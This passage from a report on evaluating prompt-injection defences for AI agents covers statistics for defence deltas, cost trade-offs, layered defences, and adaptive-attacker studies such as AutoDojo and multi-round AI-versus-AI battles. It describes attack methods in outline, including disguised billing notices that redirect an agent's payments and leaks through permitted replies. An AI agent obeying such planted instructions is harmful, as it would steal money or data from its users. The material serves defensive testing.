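The absolute reduction is the number of successful attacks the filter prevents per 100 cases. The relative reduction is the share of otherwise successful attacks that it prevents. Here the filter prevents 35 successes per 100 cases for both attackers, but the adaptive attacker still succeeds five times as often as the static one.

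Either reduction can mislead when reported without the baseline. A fall from 0.2% to 0.1% is a relative reduction of 50%, though it prevents only one success per 1,000 attacks. The absolute reduction can't exceed the baseline, so a good defence will look useless on a model that already resists the attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on an undefended agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, so no defence could have lowered the success rate by more than 0.3 percentage points.

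The change in benign utility is the share of clean tasks the agent completes with the defence minus the share it completes without it. Testers should also measure useful work under attack. As He and colleagues argue, a defence hasn't solved the problem if it stops the attack by dropping the user's task. A filter that ends the whole run when it finds a planted message blocks the attack, but it also lets any stranger stop the agent's work by emailing it such a message.

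False alarms explain part of a utility loss, and their rate depends on what the tester counts. If a filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless emails and its errors are independent, it will raise a false alarm in about 18% of tasks that involve reading ten harmless emails. Some defences ask the user to approve a suspicious action instead of blocking it. The task may still succeed, but the user loses time and may start approving everything. Narisetty and colleagues therefore include the rate of these approval requests in their proposed test protocol.

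Defences vary widely in how much delay and computation they add. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes a defence that adds 23 milliseconds each time the system retrieves a text and 45 milliseconds each time it writes an answer. Together, these delays are about 2% of the 3.2 seconds the model takes to answer. Progent, at the other extreme, increases model calls 15-fold, which a company might accept for bank transfers but not for sorting newsletters.

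### Keeping the comparison fair

The difference between the two rates measures the defence only if nothing else changes. Both tests need the same model and the same software around it, because both affect the result. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) tested one model with the same malicious add-on in three agent programs. In one program the model refused every time, and in the other two the attack succeeded 90% and 95% of the time. If a tester ran the undefended test in one of those two programs and the defended test in the first, a useless defence could appear to reduce the attack's success rate by 90 or 95 percentage points.

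The tasks and the grader must also be the same. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, says the scoring criteria and graders should always match. It allows prompts and settings to vary if the goal is to get the best performance from each model. Even the same grader may make different mistakes with and without the defence.

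NAAIMES's distinction is useful for attacks too. The attacker's goal, access and budget should be the same with and without the defence, but the attack text should be whatever works best in each condition. Otherwise the comparison is biased. In Jia and colleagues' re-test, for example, hand-written attacks adapted to the defences did worse on the undefended model than ordinary ones. Using the adapted attacks throughout would give SecAlign a reduction of 27 points on one set of questions, while using the better hand-written attack for each model would give it 46.

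In the invented test, somebody might compare the static attacker's 40% without the filter to the adaptive attacker's 25% with it, which would give a reduction of 15 points. Comparing the adaptive attacker's 60% without the filter to the static attacker's 5% with it would give 55 points. Both comparisons are wrong because they mix results from different attackers. The filter reduced each attacker's rate by 35 points.

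This mistake is easy to make with the Progent experiment by Narisetty and colleagues. They measured a 25.8% success rate for standard attacks without Progent and 2.6% for adaptive attacks with it. Comparing those two figures would suggest a tenfold reduction, but they never ran the adaptive attack on the undefended agent. If the adaptive attack was simply weaker, it would have succeeded less often there too, and Progent would account for less of the difference. Their comparison of standard attacks with and without Progent doesn't have this problem.

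Ma and colleagues let their attacker adapt separately to each defence and to the undefended agent. The attacker learns only whether each attempt worked, and gets the same number of rounds against each. On GPT-4o-mini, the static attack never got past the filter PIGuard, but the adaptive attacker succeeded in 28.0% of cases, which shows that the static test was too easy. Measuring how much PIGuard helped also requires the adaptive attacker's success rate without a defence, which was 52.4%. PIGuard therefore prevented a little under half of the adaptive attacker's successes.

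Even this comparison may slightly understate PIGuard's effect. Ma and colleagues required each new attack to differ from any of the existing attacks the search started from, so their adaptive attacker sometimes did worse than the static one, mostly against weak defences. A real attacker would reuse the old attack in those cases. If an old attack would have worked more than 52.4% of the time on the undefended agent, the baseline is too low and PIGuard's true effect is larger.

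### How precise is the 35-point reduction?

With only 200 cases, some of the measured reduction could be luck. The company can estimate how much by looking at each case's result with and without the filter. The cases stay paired even though the attack texts differ, because each pair has the same user task and attacker goal. Suppose the adaptive results were:

| | Attack succeeds with the filter | Attack fails with the filter | Total |
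|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds without the filter | 45 | 75 | 120 |
| Attack fails without the filter | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the uncertainty from the difference within each pair. Each case scores +1 if the attack succeeds only without the filter, −1 if it succeeds only with the filter, and 0 if the result is the same both times. The average is (75 − 5)/200 = 0.35, the 35-point reduction.

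The variance measures how much the scores differ from that average. There are 80 scores of +1 or −1, so the squares of the scores add up to 80, and

variance = (80 − 200 × 0.35²)/199 = 0.279

The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error in the average, is the square root of 0.279/200, or 3.7 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 7.3 points, on either side of the estimated 35-point reduction, from about 28 to 42 points.

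If the company treated the paired results as two unrelated samples, the interval would be 26 to 44 points. That is wider because it counts the difference between easy and hard cases twice, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains. Pairing removes some of this noise without extra tests, but only if the company keeps the result of every case. Nobody could calculate the narrower interval from the published rates of 60% and 25% alone.

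McNemar's test uses the same information to check whether there is any real difference. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the formula as (|*b* − *c*| − 1)²/(*b* + *c*), where *b* and *c* are the numbers of pairs that changed in each direction. Here that is 69²/80, or about 60, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The calculation leaves out the 120 unchanged pairs because they don't indicate which condition is safer. The interval is more useful to the company because it shows how large the improvement might be.

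The other security numbers also need intervals. The residual attack success rate of 25% has an interval of about 19% to 31%. A standard approximation for paired data gives an interval of 48% to 67% for the relative reduction of 58.3%.

The counts also show that in five cases the attack succeeded only with the filter. The averages hide this, because a filter that prevented 70 attacks and enabled none would have the same 35-point reduction, as would one that prevented 120 and enabled 50. The five cases may be due to chance, since agents and attack searches both vary from run to run, but the company should repeat them and read the records. The filter could make some attacks easier if it removes a colleague's warning but leaves the planted message in place.

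Detecting small differences takes many more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in attack success from 10% to 5%, a tester needs about 430 cases in each condition if the paired results are unrelated. If every attack that beats the defence also beats the undefended agent, about 150 pairs are enough. Free tools such as *evalci* (2026), a program for comparing tests of language models, can do these calculations.

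### When 200 cases are fewer than they look

The interval of 28 to 42 points assumes that the cases are independent. But the company may have made them by pairing each of 20 user tasks with ten attacker goals. The agent may ignore all ten goals when its task is to count today's appointments, because it only has to read and answer, but obey most of them when its task is to carry out a to-do list. The company then learns less from ten results for one task than it would from ten results for unrelated tasks.

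Miller solves this by treating each group of related cases as a cluster. For each task, the company subtracts the overall average of 0.35 from each of the ten scores and adds up the results. It then squares the 20 totals, adds them together, takes the square root and divides by 200 to get the standard error. If the scores within a task tend to be similar, their deviations add up instead of cancelling out, and the standard error grows.

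With *m* equally correlated cases per task, the variance grows by a factor of roughly 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the correlation between two cases with the same task. If *r* is 0.2, ten cases per task raise the variance by a factor of 2.8 and widen the interval to about 23 to 47 points. The filter still clearly helps, but the company's estimate of how much is far less precise. Even this interval is slightly too narrow, because the usual multiplier of 1.96 is meant for more than 20 clusters.

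This adjustment can be large. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times as large as the unclustered one. On another reading test it was only 10% larger, so testers have to calculate the effect instead of assuming a standard correction.

Cases can share an attacker goal or an attack text as well as a user task. Ma and colleagues' attacker writes one planted message for a particular goal and place, then tries it on every user request that would lead the agent to read it. An unusually good message may succeed on many requests, so a tester using this design should cluster by planted message as well as by task.

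Repeated runs don't solve the problem. If the company ran each of the 200 cases five times, it would have 1,000 results but still only 20 user tasks. Miller advises averaging the runs for each case before calculating the standard error. In Narisetty and colleagues' three runs, the average attack success rate with Progent varied by only about 0.3 points. This shows that the result is repeatable but gives little evidence of how Progent would do on other tasks, because all three runs used the same eight user tasks in each setting, with the agent's randomness set to zero.

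Testers therefore need to decide whether their result is about only the cases they tested or about similar cases in general. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* shows that these two claims need different intervals. A difference between two models can be clear on a fixed set of questions but uncertain for the larger population of similar questions. A company usually wants to know about its users' future tasks, so it needs the interval for the larger population, which is wider. Neither interval covers kinds of attack that were missing from the test.

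Comparing several defences also raises the chance that a useless one will appear to work. If a tester compared ten useless defences with the baseline at the 5% level, at least one would appear to work about 40% of the time, assuming independent tests. *evalci* can correct for this, and it counts every comparison, including any that a researcher might prefer to leave out. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired and clustered methods to several systems at once.

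An average can also hide a difference that matters to a company. Against PIGuard, Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacker succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user specified the action and all its details, but in 54.2% of cases where the user left the choice of action to a document. A company whose users mostly delegate whole to-do lists should therefore compare the results for that kind of task with and without the defence.

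### How much useful work is the security worth?

Suppose the company also gives the agent 200 clean tasks. The agent completes 160 of them (80%) without the filter and 140 (70%) with it. The filter wrongly blocks 12 clean inboxes, so false alarms can explain at most 12 of the 20 lost tasks. In the rest of the lost tasks, the filter may have removed part of a harmless email that the agent needed.

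Whether this is a good trade depends on how often attackers try and how much a breach costs. Let *q* be the share of tasks in which somebody attacks, *L* the loss from a successful attack, *V* the value of a completed task and *C* the cost of running the defence on one task. If *u* is the loss in benign utility, the defence is worth using when

*q* × (*U* − *D*) × *L* > *u* × *V* + *C*

The left side is the average loss the defence prevents per task, and the right side is what the company gives up per task to use it. Suppose one task in 1,000 is attacked, a completed task is worth $1, and running the filter costs nothing. The filter is worthwhile if a breach costs more than $286, which is $0.10 / (0.001 × 0.35). If the filter cost one cent per task to run, the threshold would rise to $314.

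The company might also consider strict rules that lower attack success to 5% but let the agent complete only 40% of its tasks. The table shows the value of 1,000 tasks, minus expected losses, for four breach costs.

| Choice | $100 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with no defence | $740 | $200 | −$2,200 | −$11,200 |
| Agent with the filter | $675 | $450 | −$550 | −$4,300 |
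| Agent with strict rules | $395 | $350 | $150 | −$600 |
| No agent | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Each choice is best in one of the columns. The filter has the highest value if a breach costs between $286 and $1,500, and the strict rules have the highest value between $1,500 and $8,000. Above $8,000, even the strict rules leave too much risk, so the company should do the work without the agent. The company could also divide the work, using the undefended agent for newsletters and the strict rules for contracts.

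The thresholds are much less certain than they look. If 26 clean tasks succeeded only without the filter and six only with it, the ten-point utility loss would have a 95% interval of about 5 to 15 points. That alone would put the $286 threshold anywhere from about $130 to $440. The attack rate is even harder to estimate, and the thresholds are inversely proportional to it. If attackers targeted one task in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the filter would be worthwhile if a breach cost more than $29.

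Attackers may also try harder when the inbox contains something valuable, so *q* and *L* can rise together. If attackers can try repeatedly, the company should replace each of the two attack success rates with the chance of at least one success in the number of attempts it expects. Some losses, such as a leaked medical record, are hard to express in dollars. For these, the company could set a maximum for the attack success rate that remains with a defence in place, and choose the most useful defence that meets it.

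### Testing layered defences

Companies often combine defences, hoping one will catch what another misses. Testing each defence separately can't show whether this works. Suppose two filters each stop 75 of 100 attacks that would otherwise succeed. If they miss the same 25 attacks, adding the second filter stops no more attacks. If their misses are unrelated, about six attacks get past both, and if the misses don't overlap at all, none do. An adaptive attacker makes overlap more likely by searching for messages that both filters miss.

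*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* reports how much each layer of a three-layer defence contributes. A content filter cut the success rate of the simplest attacks by 78%, but cut the rate for the most sophisticated by only 42%. Guardrails, which are extra rules for the model, cut success rates by 62–67%. A final check on the model's answers stopped about 60% of the attacks that got past the other two layers.

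Only a test of the full combination can show what share of sophisticated attacks gets past every step. Multiplying the shares that remain after each step gives about 8% (58% × roughly 35% × 40%), but this assumes that the guardrails work as well on attacks that have already fooled the filter as they do on attacks in general. Attacks that fool the filter may be better disguised, and so harder for the guardrails to stop too.

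A tester should run the agent with no defence, with each layer alone, with all the layers together, and with all the layers except one. Comparing the last two shows what a layer adds to the others, which may be very different from what it achieves alone. For example, two similar filters might each cut attack success from 60% to 25%, while the pair cuts it to 22%. Each filter lowers attack success by 35 percentage points alone, but by only three when added to the other. A company using both could remove either one with little loss of security, but removing both would return attack success to 60%.

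Deep and colleagues tested each of their chatbot defences alone, all of them together, and all of them without the output filter. The output filter alone had a perfect score, so the comparison couldn't measure whether the other layers added any protection. They could still have added false alarms and delay. To find out whether the other layers helped, the researchers would have needed attacks that sometimes got past the output filter and a scorer that detected when they did.

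The attacker should adapt again whenever the tester removes a layer. Otherwise the attacker is still using messages written to get past the removed layer, and may miss easier attacks that the layer used to stop. The test would then underestimate how much protection the layer provided.

Useful work also has to be measured with all the defences running together. Three filters that each wrongly stop 5% of harmless emails would together stop about 14% if their errors were independent, but only 5% if they all stopped the same emails. A company that adds defences one at a time may find each extra loss acceptable without noticing how large the total has become.

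### Existing guidance

The industry association MLCommons has a measure that resembles the defence delta but measures the effect of an attack rather than a defence. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) defines a "Resilience Gap" as the share of a system's answers that are acceptable under ordinary conditions minus the share that are acceptable under jailbreak attack, using the same evaluators for both. MLCommons tested 39 models, and all did worse under attack.

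The gap compares one system with and without an attack, while the defence delta compares an attacked system with and without a defence. Suppose 95% of a chatbot's answers are acceptable normally and 55% under attack, a gap of 40 points. Adding a filter raises these figures to 97% and 80%, a gap of 17 points. The gap has shrunk by 23 points, but the share of unacceptable answers under attack has fallen by 25 points, from 45% to 20%. These reductions differ because the filter also improved the chatbot's answers when it wasn't under attack.

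A small gap isn't necessarily good either. A chatbot that gives acceptable answers 60% of the time in both conditions has no gap, but still gives many harmful answers. A chatbot that refuses every request also has no gap, because the benchmark counts a refusal as acceptable. The benchmark uses widely known jailbreaks, so it doesn't measure resistance to adaptive attacks. A company could still measure a defence by running the benchmark with and without the defence and adding a test of useful work.

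In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft of more general guidance for people who test language models and agents (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises testers to analyse statistical uncertainty, consider releasing results for individual test items, and qualify their claims. It also lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want testers to also report how results vary between runs and how severe the failures are. Both would help in measuring defences. For example, a filter that stops many harmless pranks but misses the theft of a contract could still greatly reduce the average rate of successful attacks.

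These documents don't provide a full method for testing a defence. NAAIMES builds on NIST's draft but explicitly excludes searching for vulnerabilities and testing safeguards. In November 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, which should help testers describe what they attacked. It defines terms and concepts but doesn't explain how to measure how much a defence helps.

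The reporting table combines the published advice with items that follow from the arguments above. Its numbers come from the invented adaptive test, assuming 20 user tasks and a correlation of 0.2 within each task.

| What to report | In the invented test | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Test settings | Same model, agent software, tasks and dates with and without the filter | Published: NIST's draft, on documenting settings. Argument above: matching them |
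| Grader | Same check for whether the contract left the drive | Published: NAAIMES |
| Attacker | Same goals, access and budget; adapts separately with and without the filter | Argument above |
| Number of cases and clusters | 200 cases, 20 user tasks | Published: Miller |
| Attack success without and with the defence | Static: 40% and 5%. Adaptive: 60% and 25% | Argument above |
| Absolute reduction, with a paired and clustered interval | 35 points (about 23 to 47) | Published: Miller, for differences between models |
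| Relative reduction | 58.3% | Argument above |
| Paired counts | 45 both, 75 only without, 5 only with, 75 neither | Argument above |
| Change in benign utility | Down 10 points, from 80% to 70% | Published: He and colleagues |
| False alarms | 12 of 200 clean inboxes (6%) | Argument above |
| Added cost and delay | Money and seconds per task | Published: Narisetty and colleagues, as monitoring overhead |
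| Contribution of each layer | Not applicable, as there is one filter; otherwise test each alone, all together, and all but one | Argument above |
| Individual results and transcripts | All 200 pairs, with attack texts withheld where publication would be dangerous | Published: NIST's draft. Argument above: withholding |

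## Re-testing defences against attackers who adapt

If an adaptive attacker gets past a filter in 25% of inboxes, that rate depends on the attacker as much as on the filter. A more patient attacker might get past it in 60%. Researchers working on image classifiers reduced this problem in 2020 by adopting one strong attack that anyone could run. No equally dependable attack exists for language models, so anyone who re-tests an agent's defences has to choose how hard to attack them and report that choice.

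### The standard attack on image classifiers

The usual gradient attack on an image classifier changes the pixels in small steps and keeps each one within a fixed distance of its original value. It can fail simply because the tester chose a bad step size, and the developer of a defence has little reason to look for a better one. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a suite of attacks that testers don't have to tune. It combines two improved versions of the usual attack with two existing attacks that complement them. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from recent papers. All but one were less accurate under attack than their papers had reported, often by more than 10%.

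Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used AutoAttack for *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard with more than 120 evaluations. They saw a risk that people would build defences that beat AutoAttack and little else, so they also invited outsiders to submit results from adaptive attacks. In the software's FAQ, the RobustBench developers call adaptive tests very useful but slow, and "not standardized by definition". They argue that a standard attack is mostly accurate enough if the leaderboard restricts which kinds of model it accepts.

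A standard attack can also be easy to detect, which makes it an odd choice of standard. At its usual setting, AutoAttack may change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), even simple detectors spotted nearly all the resulting images, so the attack would seldom succeed against a system that included one. The RobustBench leaderboard still gave researchers a common minimum test, because a classifier that fails under small pixel changes isn't robust.

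### Why text is harder

Researchers have not agreed on a comparable minimum for language models. Rando and colleagues note that researchers almost always let the attacker write anything at all, so there is no shared limit under which to compare two defences. The problem is worse because text is hard to optimise and providers update hosted models without notice.

Rando and colleagues' other main complaint, that harm is hard to define, matters less for agents, because code can check whether a contract left the drive. But finding a strong attack is still difficult. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* adapted two well-known jailbreak methods to AgentDojo. On a small open model, gradient search succeeded 24.1% of the time, and TAP, in which one model writes messages and another scores the agent's response, succeeded 45.2% of the time. TAP's success depended on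 the model writing the messages. More capable models wrote better ones, but some safety-trained models refused to help. Messages optimised on small models didn't work on OpenAI's GPT-5, and even TAP aimed directly at GPT-5 succeeded only about 5% of the time. A tester who picked the wrong method or attacking model could easily overestimate a defence.

### AutoDojo

Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to make adaptive tests practical to repeat. Each search has one attacker goal, such as a payment to the attacker's account, and one place where the attacker can write, such as a bill that the agent will read. The software first tries existing attacks and ranks them by how many different user requests they hijack. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then analyses why the top five succeeded or failed and writes a new message. The software tests that message on the defended agent and adds the result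 to the ranking. After six rounds, it returns the best new message.

The only feedback the attacking model receives is how often each message worked, which a real attacker could measure by counting the payments that arrive. The model has general knowledge of the main kinds of defence, but no information about what the user asked, how the agent replied or which defence is in place.

The researchers tested ten defences and five models on 389 AgentDojo cases from the banking, Slack and travel settings. They left out the workspace setting because agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of its cases. The table shows their results for GPT-4o-mini.

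| Defence | Static attack | AutoDojo | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder (prompting) | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting (prompting) | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| Progent (limits actions) | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
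| DRIFT (limits actions) | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE (limits actions) | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL (limits actions) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

The adaptive results favour Progent over PIGuard, although a developer relying on the static results would choose PIGuard. Progent also leaves the agent able to do far more useful work. CaMeL stopped every attack on this model and let through at most 1.8% on the other four, but it greatly reduced the agent's useful work. These results are better evidence for CaMeL than earlier tests because the attacker could adapt after failed attempts.

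However, the attacker didn't know CaMeL's design and wasn't told to look for harmful actions that its policies allow. The results for Progent and DRIFT may also be too favourable. Both defences consult a second language model. To save money, the researchers used a cheaper one during the search than in the final test, so the attacks were optimised against slightly different defences. Some of the researchers who ran these tests also developed ROPE. The results have no error bars, so small differences between the defences mean little.

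As with PIGuard, AutoDojo's attacks on the ProtectAI filter worked best when the user left decisions to what the agent read. On GPT-4o-mini, they succeeded in 3.9% of cases where the user specified everything, 18.5% where the user named the action but left the details to a document (as in "pay this bill"), and 45.8% where the user asked the agent to do whatever a document said.

In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, a user asked the agent to pay a bill. The stock attack addressed the assistant directly, and PIGuard removed nearly all of it. AutoDojo's version looked like a routine billing notice that gave a different account, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker. A malicious instruction doesn't have to look out of place when the document is supposed to tell the agent what to do.

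The 45.8% is a rough estimate because only four user tasks, making up 24 of the 389 cases, were as open-ended as that last kind. In a second benchmark with 12 such tasks, the pattern held in two settings but not in the third, where the undefended agent was highly vulnerable whatever the user had specified. A developer could give the agent tighter permissions for the most open-ended requests.

A larger budget helped AutoDojo only a little. Its success rate against PIGuard was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Giving the attacking model the filter's scores and the reason each message had failed lowered the success rate to 23.4%, apparently because its messages became tailored to passing the filter and no longer persuaded the agent. Against PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoDojo's success rate was only 4.6%, far below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues' larger search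 reached on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models and cases differ, so the gap doesn't measure the value of a bigger budget, but it shows that quoting AutoDojo's result as PIGuard's failure rate would be unwise.

### Twenty-one scenarios and fifteen rounds

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) studies what happens when the attacker gets more tries. In each of its 21 scenarios, a model has a job, such as reviewing expense claims, and receives text that the attacker wrote. Code checks whether the model's answer breaks a rule, for instance by approving a particular claim. Eleven scenarios involve indirect prompt injection, and most of the others involve leaked data. The models have no tools, so an attack counts as successful if the model gives a forbidden answer, even though it can't carry out any action.

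The attacker is also a language model. It sees the target's answer and the score after each round and can try up to 15 times. The target starts every round with no memory of the previous ones. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles. Each pairing played five battles in each scenario, for a total of 945. The table shows the share of battles the attacker had won by each round.

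| Rounds allowed | Against Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test with one round would have made all three models look nearly perfect. The rates were still rising at round 15, when the researchers stopped to save computing. But they had revised the scenarios during development so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds. The steep rise is therefore partly a result of the design, and the rates might rise differently on ordinary tasks.

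The attacker did better because it learned from its failures, not just because it tried more often. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 battles, while one that had the same 15 attempts but couldn't see earlier ones won none of 36. The attacker's success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5% when the target could remember earlier rounds. An agent that receives a stranger's emails in separate sessions would lack that memory and so be more vulnerable.

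Attack success depended heavily on which model attacked. Opus 4.6 won 16.8% of the battles in which it attacked, Gemini 12.1% and GPT-5.4 only 5.4%. A tester who used only GPT-5.4 would have broken Opus 4.6 in 3 of 105 battles, while Opus 4.6 broke itself in 15 of 105. Together, the three attackers found about twice as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, though they also had three times as many battles.

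Jain and colleagues also tested a simple defence, a paragraph telling the model to distrust later additions that contradict the main document. It reduced the attacker's success rate from 40.7% to 25.9% on six scenarios. In two scenarios where the attacker pretended to have authority, successes fell from 23 of 90 to none. In one where the attacker tried to extract another user's password, they won 18 of 45 battles both with and without the paragraph. A small trial found no loss on ordinary requests. So extra prompting can still help against an attacker who adapts, at least when the prompt addresses the attacker's trick and the attacker has only 15 tries.

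A competition built on the same scenarios produced an even more encouraging result. Teams wrote protective software around one small open model, and attackers had up to ten rounds. One team's version lost 8.5% of its battles, compared with 29.6% for the organisers' basic version, and both did well on ordinary requests. However, the ordinary requests came from other scenarios and may have been tested on earlier versions of the software, so the good scores may not apply to exactly the same defences that faced the attackers.

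### A protocol for re-testing

Before testing its email filter, the company from the previous section should write down what the attacker wants, what counts as success, and the attack budget in messages, computing, money and human hours. Without a fixed budget, a developer can stop testing as soon as the filter looks good, and a researcher who hopes to break it can continue until it looks bad. The budget should reflect what a successful attacker could gain. An attacker might spend a week trying to steal a confidential contract, but wouldn't spend that long on a newsletter subscription.

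The tester should then tell the attacker how the defence works. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks* follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule in cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows its design. Attackers can often learn the design by buying the product. Since AutoDojo did worse with more information, the tester should also run an attacker without this information and report whichever succeeds more often.

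If ordinary code limits the agent's actions, the test needs to cover more than persuasive wording. Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol for such defences that also includes attempts to disguise where data came from, talk the user into approving a harmful action, and leak information through side effects such as errors. The tester should also try an attack that uses only permitted actions. For example, if the agent may reply to mail but not forward it, the attacker would try to get the contract's contents into a reply.

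To measure the defence delta, the tester should also run the same attacker, with the same budget, against the agent with the filter removed. If the attack fails there too, the tester has learned nothing about the filter and should look for why the attack failed. For example, the attacking model may have refused to write the messages.

Testing a defence with several automated attackers is better than using one, and people should join in once the automated attackers stop finding new weaknesses. Jain and colleagues note that people can pursue strategies that language models refuse to try. Human time is expensive, so it makes sense to reserve it for cases that have withstood the automated attacks.

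The tester should hide some of the tasks from the attacker until the end, as CAISI did in its AgentDojo tests. A message that works on requests the attacker has never seen is more dangerous than one that works only on the request it was written for. The tester should also rerun the successful messages, because an agent may obey a message once by chance. When Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attacks on the same models, 67% of the replays succeeded.

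The result should be a curve of success against effort, not a single percentage. Suppose the company's adaptive test, with its rates of 60% and 25%, allowed 50 messages per inbox. These invented figures show what the full curve might look like:

| Messages tried per inbox | Without the filter | With the filter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% | 35 points |
| 10 | 54% | 14% | 40 points |
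| 50 | 60% | 25% | 35 points |
| 200 | 62% | 40% | 22 points |

The filter's benefit shrinks from 35 points to 22 when the attacker is more persistent. An attacker needs one message to reach a 40% success rate without the filter and 200 with it. This makes the filter valuable if every failed message risks detection, but much less valuable if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the agent. Reporting only the 50-message result would omit both findings, along with the fact that the success rate with the filter is still rising.

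### When a result expires

A new model is the clearest reason to repeat the test. With PIGuard in place, AutoDojo's success rate was 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini, 10.5% on DeepSeek-v4-Flash and 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Replaying old attacks on the new model is a poor substitute for searching for new ones. In Jain and colleagues' tests, only 12% of replays succeeded on a model other than the one the attack was written for, so a new model could pass a replay test simply because nobody has written attacks for it yet.

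Old attacks are more informative if they once beat a more robust target. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the reverse. Jain and colleagues' replays fit this only in part. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 26 of 36 replays against the weaker Gemini, but attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in only 3 of 36.

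New tools and looser rules can make an old result irrelevant even if the model stays the same. When CAISI gave an AgentDojo agent access to a command line, planted messages could often make it download and run an untrusted program. Testing only the email tools would not have revealed this. A company that lets its agent forward mail for the first time should test the filter again, because a persuasive message may now be enough for an attack that was previously impossible.

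A new attack method can also overturn a result when the product hasn't changed. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI's new attacks then raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. CAISI had written them for the workspace setting, but they also worked in banking, travel and Slack.

Re-testing on a fixed schedule is a useful backstop. Gray Swan plans to update its benchmark every quarter with new scenarios and models. A company that uses a hosted model could also run a small static attack set every week. A sudden change in the score would suggest that the provider had altered something, and the company could then run the full adaptive test.

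Each published result needs a date and the exact versions of the model, the defence, the tools, the rules, the attacker and the scoring code. The scoring code is easy to forget, but changing it can change the results. In a conference abstract, Jain and colleagues gave success rates of 8.3–19.0% after 15 rounds, but their full paper gives 7.9–16.8% for the same number of battles. The difference is 13 battles, the same number that the full paper reports as ending on events its final scoring doesn't count. A broader check, which also looks for secrets in other parts of the answer, raises the total number of successes from 108 to 152. Opus 4.6 has fewer failures than GPT-5.4 on the main check (25 compared with 30) but more on the broader one (48 compared with 34).

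### Cost, impossible standards and published attacks

Automated attacks have made much of this testing affordable for developers, even after every update. Jain and colleagues' 945 battles needed about 26,000 model calls and, by their estimate, 110 million tokens (pieces of words). At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, that would cost about $550. A developer could run a small automated search after every change and save human testing for a new model or a major new permission. AutoDojo found most of its successful attacks on PIGuard within two rounds, so even a short search is worth running, although a good score on it is only weak evidence that a defence is secure.

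A more serious objection is that no defence can withstand an attacker with unlimited time and access. Rando and colleagues observe that some researchers let attackers retrain the model itself, which would defeat almost any protection built into it. That test would be unreasonable for an email agent, because the stranger controls one message and can't alter the model. A fixed budget also lets a defence succeed without being perfect. If an attack takes a week and the contract is worth only an hour's work, the defence is good enough for that contract. The standard is also achievable, since CaMeL stopped nearly every AutoDojo attack.

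Developers could also tune a defence to pass the test rather than to stop attackers. Ma and colleagues reply that if a filter were trained on AutoDojo's messages, AutoDojo would search for new ones that get past it. That would catch a filter that has memorised particular messages, but AutoDojo's attacking model works from a short menu of strategies, which a filter could learn to recognise. Another attacker already does better than AutoDojo against DRIFT. An outside tester should therefore keep at least one attacker that the developers have never seen, for much the same reason that Gray Swan keeps part of its attack data private.

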